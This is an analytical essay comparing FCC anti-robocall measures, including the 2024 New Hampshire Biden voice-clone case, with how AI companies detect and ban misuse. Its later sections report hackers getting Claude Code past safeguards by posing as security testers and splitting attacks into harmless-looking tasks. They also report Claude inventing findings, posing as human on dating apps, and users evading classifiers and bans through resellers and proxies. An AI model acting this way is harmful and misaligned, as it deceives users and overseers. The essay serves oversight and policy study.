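*The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on November 19, 2026 to bar several Chinese companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from direct access. The bar also applies to internet-calling companies that use equipment from firms on the FCC's Covered List of suppliers it considers national-security risks, which includes Huawei and ZTE.

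The vote followed a year of pressure on the same three groups. On December 8, 2025, the FCC ordered one subsidiary of each to correct its Robocall Mitigation Database filing and to explain why keeping the subsidiary in the database was not against the public interest. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC First* (2025) describes this as the first time the agency had cited national security as a reason for removal. That month the FCC also extended certification duties, including some covering national security, to more internet-calling companies.

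The bar looks weak as a measure against robocalls because it only stops companies from getting numbers directly, and robocallers already rent numbers from companies that hold them. A scammer in Asia can get an Ohio number from an American supplier at least as easily as from China Telecom. The FCC is also considering whether to revoke the direct access that risky companies already have, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026), so the vote may not have taken away numbers already in use.

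The ban is easier to justify as a security measure. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes it as part of a crackdown on both Chinese espionage and robocalls. Hawkins mentions the 2024 breach of AT&T and Verizon by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, but says that stopping scam calls is a somewhat different problem.

On November 22, China's Ministry of Commerce demanded that the United States reverse the bar and threatened countermeasures, saying that the bar broke agreements between the two countries' leaders. The FCC has removed more than a thousand mostly obscure carriers from its database without any comparable dispute. Excluding a large foreign company is more likely to provoke one, and a government that tried to exclude a major Chinese AI provider should expect a similar response.

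### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

Other countries have concentrated on false numbers. A call from abroad that shows a domestic landline number is suspicious, because a landline stays in one place. Britain's regulator requires carriers to block calls from abroad that show a UK number, with certain exceptions, according to Mondaq's *FCC Seeks Comment on New Proposed Caller Identity Verification Requirements*. Since December 2021, German carriers have had to hide any German number shown on a call from abroad. Norway has required carriers since 2013 to block calls from people with no right to the number they show, if this is technically possible and affordable. Australia's broader rules require carriers to identify, trace and block scam calls.

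The exceptions mostly exist because of travelers. A German on holiday in Spain who phones home also makes an international call with a German number, so the German rule exempts mobile numbers. Fraudsters can then display a mobile number instead. The United States can't easily copy this exemption, because American mobile and landline numbers share area codes, and a gateway carrier can't tell from the number alone which kind it is.

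#### What the FCC has proposed

In October 2025 the FCC proposed a milder approach, labeling calls from abroad. The gateway carrier would mark each one, later carriers would pass the mark along, and the recipient's phone would display it. Carriers that use software to decide which calls to block would have to count foreign origin as a factor. The FCC also proposed to ban the spoofing of US numbers on calls from abroad, according to Wiley's alert *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls*.

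It's not obvious where to put the mark showing that a call came from abroad. One option is the origin identifier in the call's signature, but each carrier invents its own codes, so the same code could mean "foreign" at one company and "Chicago office" at another. The FCC asks whether it should prescribe a standard code, and whether it could give each country its own. A mark in the signature would also be lost if the call crossed an older link that can't carry signatures.

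The FCC also raised a stricter option, in which foreign users of American numbers would move to a new area code set aside for them and gateway carriers would block foreign calls showing any other US number. Chile has tried something similar for commercial calls. Altwlkany and colleagues report that since August 2025, companies there have had to use the prefix 600 to call people they have an existing relationship with and 809 for unsolicited sales calls. A prefix is easy to understand, and it works on old telephones that can't display a warning.

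#### The objections

Some American industry figures say that blocking these calls "is not possible", according to Commsrisk. That is hard to accept as a general claim, given the British and German rules, though the American numbering plan does make blocking harder. In its questions, the FCC identifies two groups of lawful callers whom blocking could harm.

Travelers are the larger group. When American mobile customers or users of US internet-calling apps call from abroad, the numbers they use are their own. The company that issued a mobile number normally knows when the phone is roaming, so a gateway carrier could ask it before blocking a call. This would need a very fast lookup that covered every mobile company. Calls from internet-calling apps are harder to check, because customers can use the apps from anywhere. The FCC asks whether carriers can distinguish roaming calls from other foreign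 calls, and whether to exempt them. If carriers couldn't verify which calls qualified for an exemption, fraudsters could easily exploit it.

The other group is American businesses with call centers overseas. A bank's staff in Manila may show the bank's usual US number so that customers recognize it and can call back. Under the stricter option, these calls would have to show the foreign area code, and many customers would presumably stop answering. That would hurt the bank, but customers may reasonably want to know that the call comes from Manila.

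#### Does it work elsewhere?

Commsrisk says that "many" countries have reduced scams by blocking foreign calls with domestic numbers, but gives no figures. The evidence from individual countries is too indirect to settle the matter:

- Australians lost more than $3.1 billion to scams in 2023, when carriers already had a duty to block scam calls. But this total covers scams of every kind, including those that never involved a phone.
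- Telenor Linx, the international wholesale arm of the Norwegian phone company Telenor, blocks a third of all the calls it handles as fraudulent. Its own representative called this unsustainable. A high blocking count shows that a filter is busy, but it can't show how many scam calls still get through.
- In Japan, international calls rose from about 70% of fraud calls in 2024 to 80% in the first half of 2025. Callers there had evidently not given up on crossing borders in the open.

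In the broadest comparison, Altwlkany and colleagues ran a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers for nine months and gathered 8.7 million call records. They found that robocalls were a far more severe problem in the United States than in the other countries they studied. Better controls in those countries could explain the difference, but so could robocallers preferring a large, rich country where most people speak one language and calls cost almost nothing. The study compares countries with one another, rather than the same country before and after it introduced a block.

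A convincing test would compare complaints about calls showing domestic numbers before and after the rule began. It would also check whether complaints about mobile numbers, foreign numbers and text messages rose at the same time, since fraudsters might have switched to those.

Blocking may achieve less in the United States now than it would have in 2020. If fewer than 10% of traces now end abroad, most illegal calls enter through American companies or SIM boxes, and neither a foreign mark nor a block at the gateway would affect those calls. The main benefit of blocking would be to stop callers from returning to the cheaper foreign route once the FCC makes it harder for domestic shell companies to operate.

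### Did illegal calls fall?

Nobody counts illegal calls directly. The available measures count different things, and they disagree:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall Observatory honeypot | Unsolicited calls to lines that nobody uses | Down 25% to 50% over about five years to 2024 |
| PIRG Education Fund | Estimated scam and telemarketing calls nationwide | 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the most since 2019 |
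| National robocall totals | Estimated robocalls, legal ones included | 4.1 billion in December 2025, 4.2 billion in April 2026 |
| FTC Do Not Call complaints | Reports of unwanted calls | 2.12 million in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024, over 2.6 million in 2025 |
| FCC spoofing complaints | Complaints alleging illegal spoofing | 57,075 in 2021, 29,180 in 2024 |
| Reported phone-fraud losses | Money that people told the FTC they had lost | $1.1 billion in 2025 |

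#### Calls

The honeypot is the most consistent of these instruments, because researchers can monitor the same kind of line for years. Prasad and colleagues describe a slow fall in unwanted calls, which works out at roughly 6% to 13% a year. This finding contradicts an earlier study, from 2020, that found a steady rate.

But honeypots record only the calls made to their own numbers. They will miss a robocaller who buys a list of retired people's phone numbers, or a live scammer who has researched a particular victim, though they will eventually catch a robocaller who dials at random. If callers have become more selective, honeypot volumes will fall even if the public gets as many scam calls as before. Prasad and colleagues also found little overlap between the calls reaching their two honeypots, so even a large honeypot receives only part of the traffic.

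PIRG's figure covers the whole country, so it has to be an estimate. Prasad and colleagues warn that industry reports on call trends use proprietary methods that outsiders can't check. A change in the software that classifies calls could also be mistaken for a change in the calls themselves.

The two series may differ partly because they cover different dates. The honeypot data end in May 2024, while PIRG's count rose throughout the three years to 2025. By one measure, scam and telemarketing calls rose 15.6% in 2025 alone. Calls could have fallen for several years after 2019 and then risen again. But a rise that began in 2023 would overlap with the last part of the decline in the honeypot data, so the two series would still conflict for that period.

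The totals for December 2025 and April 2026 don't show a new fall. They include legal robocalls, so they can't be compared with PIRG's figure of 2.56 billion, and two separate months are too few to show a trend.

#### Complaints

The number of complaints depends on how many calls people notice and bother to report. If a phone silently blocks a call or labels it "Scam Likely", the owner has less reason to complain, even if the robocaller dials just as often. A fall in complaints is still good for the people who would have been disturbed.

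The FTC says robocall complaints fell steadily from their peak in fiscal 2017 until 2024, then rose in 2025 but stayed well below the peak. Do Not Call complaints of all kinds, including those about live sales calls, rose by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025.

The size of the rise in robocall complaints alone is unclear. Altwlkany and colleagues put robocalls at 52.7% of complaints in 2024 and 61.2% in 2025, which works out to about 1.1 million and 1.6 million. The FTC told the Senate that the 2025 number was nearly 1.1 million, which would mean no rise. The 1.6 million figure fits better with the agency's statement that complaints went up.

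Complaints to the FCC are far fewer, but they come in separate categories, which makes them more revealing about spoofing:

| Complaints to the FCC about | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 46,189 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −28% |
| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −25% |
| Illegal spoofing | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −49% |

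Spoofing complaints fell nearly twice as fast as other complaints, and they kept falling in 2024 while the others rose. This would make sense if signing calls had pushed callers from spoofed numbers to rented ones. The timing also fits, because large carriers had to start signing in mid-2021.

This is probably the best sign in the national figures that a particular control changed what callers do, but it is weak evidence. People who receive a call usually can't tell a spoofed number from a rented one, and a single complaint may count in several categories. Even if the control had this effect, callers would have changed their method rather than made fewer calls.

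#### Losses

Reported losses come closest to measuring the harm, but they include fraud by live callers, which controls on bulk calling do little to stop. The figures also leave out victims who are too embarrassed to report or never realize they were cheated.

The median loss among people who lost money to phone fraud rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025. Total losses can increase even if scammers make fewer calls, provided they choose victims better or persuade them to hand over more. A policy that halved the number of recorded car-warranty calls but did nothing about live callers impersonating banks would greatly improve the honeypot figures and barely change the losses.

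#### Who gets the credit, or the blame

Robocall complaints peaked two years before the TRACED Act and about four years before signing became compulsory, so something other than the new carrier duties must have started their long decline. The FTC attributes the decline to its law enforcement, including cases against internet-calling companies, and those cases may well have helped. Phone companies were also already offering call-blocking software, and people were learning not to answer unknown numbers.

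After that, too many things changed at once to separate their effects. Signing, the Robocall Mitigation Database and faster traceback rules all arrived in 2021, the gateway duties followed, and the FTC began threatening gateway carriers during the same period. Prasad and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline in calls to any single factor. The rise in 2025 can't be blamed on the failure of one control either. The mass removals from the database, for instance, came only in August of that year.

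Because the rules are national, there is no unaffected group of Americans to compare with everyone else. The staggered deadlines for signing calls partly make up for this, since a study could compare robocalls from large carriers with those from small carriers that did not yet have to sign. That comparison would tend to overstate the benefit, because robocallers could move from carriers that had to sign to ones that didn't. Robocalls from the large carriers would then fall even if people received as many as before.

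Together, the measures suggest that bulk robocalls fell for some years after 2019 and that a later rise has reversed much of that decline. Nothing in them suggests that phone fraud has become less harmful. The carrier controls probably made robocalling more expensive and spoofing less common, and 2025 might have been much worse without them.

### The move to text messages

Some fraud has moved off the voice network. In 2025 phone calls were the third most common way for fraudsters to make contact, behind texts and email, at 17% of reports to the FTC. Calls still led to the highest median loss per victim. The median loss to fraud that began with a text was $1,000, a little over half the figure for calls. When a scammer switches from calls to texts, the harm may therefore fall somewhat, but by less than the drop in calls suggests.

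STIR/SHAKEN signatures apply to calls but not texts, so regulators have had to start over with simpler controls for texts. The FCC says that since September 2024, mobile carriers have had to block texts that appear to come from numbers that should never send texts, such as unassigned numbers.

Where carriers filter texts well, criminals have bypassed them with SMS blasters, portable fake cell towers that send messages directly to every phone nearby. Similarly, someone running a downloaded AI model doesn't have to go through an AI company. By the end of 2024, Commsrisk had found reports of blasters in 11 countries, and it added nine more during 2025. The United States was not among them. According to Commsrisk, criminals don't bother with blasters where they have much cheaper and easier ways to send scam texts in bulk.

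## The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire, January 2024

A case of AI misuse in New Hampshire shows how signing, tracing and enforcement work together on one set of calls, which national totals can't show. On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

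### Who ordered, made and carried the calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, planned the calls and wrote the script. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined him, reconstructs that weekend from emails, texts and payment records. On Friday Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of people, to prepare about 25,000 calls for Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, who used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

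The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician. Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) reports that Carpenter said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden's campaign and that the recording would save Biden a trip to a studio. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he said, according to Fortune (2024).

Kramer also chose the number that voters would see. It belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. Kramer found her number in the campaign's public filings. He told investigators that he wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one.

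The calls then took this route:

1. Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and Sullivan's number.
2. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment and services of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership.
3. Life passed several thousand of the calls to Lingo Telecom, their originating carrier.
4. Lingo signed those calls and sent them on toward the voters' own carriers.

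Life told the FCC that there were 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) attributes 3,978 of them to Lingo. If both counts are right, other carriers originated the remaining 5,603. But shortly before the notice came out, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 calls showing Sullivan's number, which is more than Life's total. The larger figure may include failed attempts, and the FCC had no time to check it.

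### From the first complaint to Kramer's name

- **January 21:** At about 6:17 p.m., a puzzled voter calls Sullivan back. Ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers follow by 8 p.m., because the recording gives her number as the one to call to get off the list.
- **January 22:** Sullivan reports the calls to the state attorney general's office, and the press picks up the story.
- **January 23:** New Hampshire votes. Biden wins as a write-in candidate.
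- **January 31:** The Industry Traceback Group answers an FCC subpoena. It names Lingo as the originating carrier and Life as Lingo's customer.
- **February 6:** The FCC orders Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. It tells all US carriers that they may block Lingo's traffic if the company does not act within 48 hours.
- **February 7:** Life, also under subpoena, says that Voice Broadcasting sent the calls for its client, Kramer.
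- **February 23:** Carpenter tells NBC News that he made the recording for Kramer, who publicly admits his role within three days.

According to Carpenter, Kramer had assured him that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed. Spoofing hid Kramer from the voters but did not change the carriers' records of who had passed them the calls. Those records led to Lingo and Life within ten days, and Life, when asked, gave investigators Kramer's name 16 days before Carpenter made it public.

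Kramer was unusually easy to trace because he had hired an American company, used his own name and sent written instructions, and because several federal and state agencies were pursuing him at once. A caller using a stolen identity or a foreign shell company would have been much harder to find.

The trace also came too late to help voters, arriving eight days after the primary. The quickest help came from news coverage and from Sullivan, who spent Sunday evening and all of Monday correcting the message for as many people as she could. The three voters who later sued had all recognized the call as fake, and all voted.

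### An A for somebody else's number

Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 calls, claiming it had verified its customer's right to show the number. In fact, the number belonged to a mobile phone served by another company, US Cellular.

Lingo gave two different explanations for this. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with an A. In March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. It was relying on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to identify its customers and verify their numbers. In its later settlement, Lingo also cited its past checks on Life and 16 years of Life's traffic.

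Lingo had an argument, because the signing standard mentions a business agreement as one way to establish that a customer may use a number assigned by another company. The FCC replied that a carrier can't meet its duty with a blanket promise that shifts all the responsibility to the customer. That seems right, particularly here, because Kramer was a client of Voice Broadcasting, which used Life, which used Lingo. Lingo was relying on a promise made two and a half years earlier about people it had never dealt with.

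The FCC was less convincing when it wrote that proper checks would probably have exposed the hoax. Had Lingo honestly graded the calls B, they would still have gone out, and each terminating carrier's software would have had about an hour to notice something wrong. Voice Broadcasting was in a much better position to stop them. It had the recording, and it suggested adding the closing line about how to opt out, which in the court's view strongly implied that it knew what the message was. (Kramer says that the company knew nothing of his plan.)

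### Identifying the voice tool

Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting voice fraud, published its analysis on January 25. As Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, explains, the company removed noise and silence from a 39-second clip and cut the rest into 155 segments. It then compared the voice with samples from 122 speech-generating systems. Pindrop put the likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, "or a TTS system using similar components", at 99%. (TTS stands for text-to-speech.)

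ElevenLabs' own tool for recognizing audio made with its software did badly on the recording that voters heard. When Bloomberg journalists ran the phone recording through it, the tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was made with ElevenLabs, compared with 84% for Pindrop's cleaned-up version (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*). A phone call strips out much of the detail that such tools look for, and a moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said that the tool needed the original file. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, also used the tool and concluded that the voice was probably made with ElevenLabs.

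Carpenter said a month later that he had used ElevenLabs, and his statement is stronger evidence than any of these tests. The FCC cites both his statement and Pindrop's analysis.

By January 27, ElevenLabs had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. ElevenLabs declined to comment on specific incidents. If the source was right, the company found the user at least four days before the traceback group replied to the FCC. The user was presumably Carpenter, who could have led investigators directly to Kramer. Voice cloning required a credit card, so ElevenLabs should have had payment details, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it gave them to the New Hampshire authorities.

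The suspension did not affect the recording, which Kramer already had. ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians only for obvious parody, but Carpenter was still able to make the Biden clone. Pindrop urged companies like ElevenLabs to check that people have consented before customers clone their voices.

### The carrier settled and the caller refused to pay

| Party | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|
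| Lingo | FCC, August 2024 | Agreed to a $1 million penalty and three years of compliance duties |
| Lingo | Civil suit, March 2025 | Settled |
| Life and Voice Broadcasting | Civil suit, May 2025 | Settled through a consent judgment |
| Kramer | FCC, September 2024 | $6 million fine, which he refuses to pay |
| Kramer | Criminal trial, June 2025 | Acquitted on all charges |
| Kramer | Civil suit, November 2025 | Owes $22,500, which he refuses to pay, and may not run such calls again |

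#### Lingo's new duties

The FCC had proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that FCC staff had verified. The FCC's *Order* (2024) settled the case for $1 million, payable in four installments over a year. Lingo admitted the facts about its signing practices, but only for the purposes of FCC civil enforcement.

The duties may matter more than the money:

- Lingo may give an A only when it supplied the number to the caller itself.
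- Before selling a business the kind of internet phone line that Life used, it must collect records proving the company's legal name, place of formation and physical address. It must also confirm that no court or agency has ruled against the company over robocalls.
- Before passing on another carrier's calls, it must make the same checks and confirm with the traceback group that the carrier has answered its requests on time for the past 12 months.
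- It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.
- It must report any breach within 15 days, and the FCC can add a year to the three-year term for each one.

The limit on A attestations would have changed the grade on Kramer's calls. The customer checks might not have kept Life out, since Life was a real business and a longtime customer. The plaintiffs in the civil suit alleged that Life had a record of citations over robocalls, but a citation might not count as a final ruling.

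#### The proceedings against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing with intent to defraud and cause harm, an offense that does not depend on whether the voice is real. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls and doubled the total because his conduct was egregious. Kramer never gave a substantive answer to the proposed fine. The Justice Department was supposed to collect if he did not pay within 30 days, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he was still refusing to pay.

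New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. A Belknap County jury acquitted him on June 13, 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

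The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting group, and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024, and Kramer never answered the suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not protect him because the civil claims rested on different laws and required less proof. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal robocall law and $2,000 under state election law, and the judge tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The order also bars him from similar schemes nationwide.

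The judgment, which the League of Women Voters called a "critical precedent", is a fairly weak one because a defendant who doesn't appear is treated as conceding the facts alleged against him. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act at issue. Its earlier refusal to dismiss the claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting, which contested them, is probably more useful to future plaintiffs.

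All three companies settled, while Kramer mostly ignored the proceedings. Unlike Kramer, Lingo needed the FCC's permission and other carriers' cooperation to stay in business. The League did not sue ElevenLabs.

### The ruling on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed in a ruling that this includes voices generated by AI, such as cloned voices.

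The ruling made little difference to Kramer's case, because his message was a recording, which the act would have covered even if Biden had read the script himself. It matters more for software that generates its side of a conversation during the call, because a caller might otherwise argue that nothing was prerecorded. The ruling applies to people who make calls, so it gave companies like ElevenLabs no new duties.

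### If the voice had come from a private computer

If Kramer had cloned the voice himself, using an open-weight model on his own computer, there would have been no ElevenLabs account to suspend and no credit card to look up. Pindrop might still have recognized the model, but nobody could have learned from that which of the people who had downloaded it made the recording. Carpenter would not have been involved, so he would have had no emails or payment records to hand over.

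The phone trail would have been the same, because Kramer would still have needed Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo to reach the voters, and Life would still have named him on February 7. Investigators would have lost only some useful evidence of how he made the recording.

The larger loss would have been the chance to prevent the calls. ElevenLabs could have refused to clone a president's voice, which no company could have done if the software had run on the user's own computer. That chance made no difference in January 2024 because ElevenLabs didn't use it. A consent check that worked would make it more useful.

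The phone records were sufficient only because Kramer chose to spread the clip by phone. If he had posted it anonymously online, the traceback group would have had no call to trace. The ElevenLabs account might then have been one of the best leads, along with the website's records about the person who posted the clip. If he had also made the clip with a model on his own computer, only the website's records would have been left.

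## Companies that sell access to AI models

Like Lingo Telecom, ElevenLabs provided its service through a customer account and could have refused the work. Its own servers produced the fake Biden recording, so it could also have checked the words and the voice first, an advantage over any carrier.

An API provider is therefore the nearest AI counterpart to an originating carrier. On paper it is better equipped:

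| | Originating carrier | API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the customer | Account and payment details | Account and payment details |
| Sees of each use | The numbers, the time and the length of the call | The whole request and the whole answer |
| Can do | Refuse calls, close the account | Refuse requests, close the account |
| Must do under US law | Vet customers, answer traces within 24 hours, stay in the FCC's database | Nothing equivalent to the trace or the database |

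Seeing the content of conversations is of limited help in detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, Anthropic's model, posed as human users. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like one from an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The apps deceived users through advertising that promised real people, which never passed through Anthropic's servers.

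### From sign-up to ban

A provider's controls begin when a customer opens an account, usually with an email address and a payment method. Some providers ask for more only when something looks wrong. Anthropic, for example, can require proof of identity if it detects signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't supply it. The FCC's proposals would have carriers check customers before signing a contract with them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models already in use, identifies one difficulty with copying that approach, which is that API providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, while checks on customers who rent computers to train a model involve a few large buyers with long jobs.

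Sensitive uses call for stricter checks. Anthropic concluded from several biology cases that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programs for users it has vetted. The same answer can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the company can't tell from the request alone which one the customer intends.

The provider then screens requests automatically with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize a category of content. A classifier can block either a request or an answer. Classifiers work best on narrow subjects. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher studying a dangerous flu virus did all the work on two weaker, less protected models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of content. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

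Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps investigators take to follow up on what the software finds. They study what the customer was doing, identify the customer if they can, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers, and share what they learned with governments and other companies where relevant. They also look for technical signs that many accounts belong to one organization, since banning accounts one at a time achieves little against someone who has thousands.

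Public reports describe only a small part of this work. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. The published cases are the most striking ones and come from the companies themselves. They can show how a control worked or failed on a particular occasion, but not what share of misuse a provider catches.

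### Three bans and what followed

#### A hacking campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results.

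The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Their sustained activity, at rates no human could match, eventually exposed them.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and authorities. The Industry Traceback Group took about as long to name Lingo after the New Hampshire calls, but it had no power to cut anyone off. Attackers continued to use the operation's method after the bans. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding it among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and publicly available software now reproduces much of it.

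#### Propaganda from Russia and Iran

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI doesn't serve either country, so both groups disguised their location.

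The Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports gave OpenAI an account of the whole operation, including parts that involved no AI, though the operatives sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. A phone carrier could not learn this much from its call records.

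The bans came about 15 months after the first Iranian article that OpenAI identified, which appeared in July 2025. The company could not establish who was behind the articles. It was up to the publishers to remove them. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21, took down the author pages, but posts by one of the invented journalists were still up in Daily Kos's community section when NPR reported the story.

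#### A platform for life scientists

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how easily a virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic's investigators found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

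Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to shut down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic, and informed governments and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partner companies with zero-data-retention agreements, under which nobody stores the content of requests after answering them. The platform also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

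A banned customer can often regain access or switch to another company's tools without any elaborate platform. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed in October 2024 was back on ChatGPT by the following year and also used other companies' tools to make videos. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

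### Resellers and false accounts

The life-science platform resold model access to people the provider had never dealt with, much as a careless intermediate carrier passes on calls from companies it hasn't checked.

The best-documented resale networks serve AI companies that want to copy a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is standard, but American providers' terms restrict using it on their models to build competing ones. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes requests that went directly to the provider and others that went through cloud companies, aggregators or a gray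 market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Aggregators sell access to many models through one account and remove information about the user. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

Anthropic's figures show how differently these networks can spread their traffic. The last column divides the requests evenly among the accounts:

| Company | Period | Requests to Claude | False accounts | Requests per account per day |
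|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Ten days | Over 3 million | 273 | About 1,100 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages probably understate how busy each account was while in use, because networks rotate their accounts. Still, an account that sends 1,100 requests a day is easy to notice, unlike one that sends six, which could pass for an office worker's. Moonshot's network disguised heavy use much as a SIM box does.

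Banning accounts has not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Lawfare notes that in February 2026 Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs in total. Anthropic now attributes 151 million to Alibaba alone between May and July, though better detection may explain some of that increase. ASIS International reports that a US House committee also found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American companies tightened their controls.

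Resale also hides who originally made a request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. One request came from engineers building a police surveillance system in China, who believed they were using DeepSeek. In such a chain, Anthropic is more like a carrier in the middle of a call's route than the originating carrier, because it knows only which account sent it the request. American carriers are legally required to know who sends them traffic and to disclose it when asked, but AI resellers are not, and the dishonest ones sell anonymity as part of the service.

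The accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American AI companies are themselves being sued for training on other people's work. But the account networks matter regardless of one's view of distillation, because anyone can rent them. The dating-app studio also used Chinese resellers.

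Providers probably watch for distillation more closely than they would if it didn't hurt their business. It helps their competitors, and some of the accounts involved are paid for with stolen cards. But a scammer who pays for an ordinary subscription brings in revenue, as an illegal robocaller does for a carrier.

### Several hosts, one model

Anthropic and OpenAI can decide who uses the models that only they and their partners serve. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because any company with suitable computers can become an inference host, and several hosts often serve the same model. Each host can check its customers and screen their requests, as OpenAI can, but the model's developer sees none of this traffic.

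Suppose ten hosts serve the same model and nine ban a scammer. The tenth can still sell the scammer the same answers, so the bans only cause a delay while the scammer opens another account. Protection is therefore only as strong as the laxest host a customer can find. The phone network had the same weakness until the FCC began making carriers refuse traffic from companies it had removed.

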